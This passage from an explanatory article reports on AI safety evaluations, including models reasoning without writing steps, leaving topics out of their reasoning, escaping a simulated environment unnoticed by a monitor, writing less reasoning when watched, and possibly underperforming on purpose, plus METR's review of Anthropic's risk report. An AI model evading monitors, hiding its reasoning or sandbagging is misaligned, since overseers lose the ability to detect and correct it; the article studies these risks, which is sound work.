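- **Reasoning without writing.** GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. A monitor can't read steps that a model never writes.
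- **Leaving things out.** Recent models are better at keeping a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.
- **Getting past a monitor.** When AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. This monitor saw only the actions.

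Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

OpenAI also found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. Mazeika warns that training may accidentally teach models to do this if they earn more reward when the monitor fails to detect how they got their results.

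Written reasoning is still much better than having no evidence of what a model will do. Jordan Taylor, who led the AISI study, wrote in a personal comment that models that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, through their reasoning or because they admit it, but that today's conditions may make this unusually easy. Like a failure found in a search, a written plan to cheat is a strong reason to expect cheating, but finding no plan has become a poor reason to expect no cheating, especially on tasks short enough for the model to work out without writing.

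### What METR concluded about the risk

Anthropic has tried to combine all this evidence into an overall judgement. In its August 2026 report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) as "low". The Japanese technology site @IT notes in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* that the previous rating, in February, was "very low".

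METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

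The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

A model needs both the inclination and the ability to cause a catastrophe. Evidence about inclination comes largely from tests that the model may recognise and from reasoning that may be incomplete. If the model can't do serious damage without getting caught, its inclinations matter much less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

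That claim also rests on tests. Leela failed to play checkmates that its network had already worked out, so poor performance doesn't prove inability, and a language model might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. METR's agreement applied to the models of July 2026. AISI's monitor missed 45% of the escape attempts by a later model, so Anthropic can't assume that new models have the same limited ability without measuring it again.
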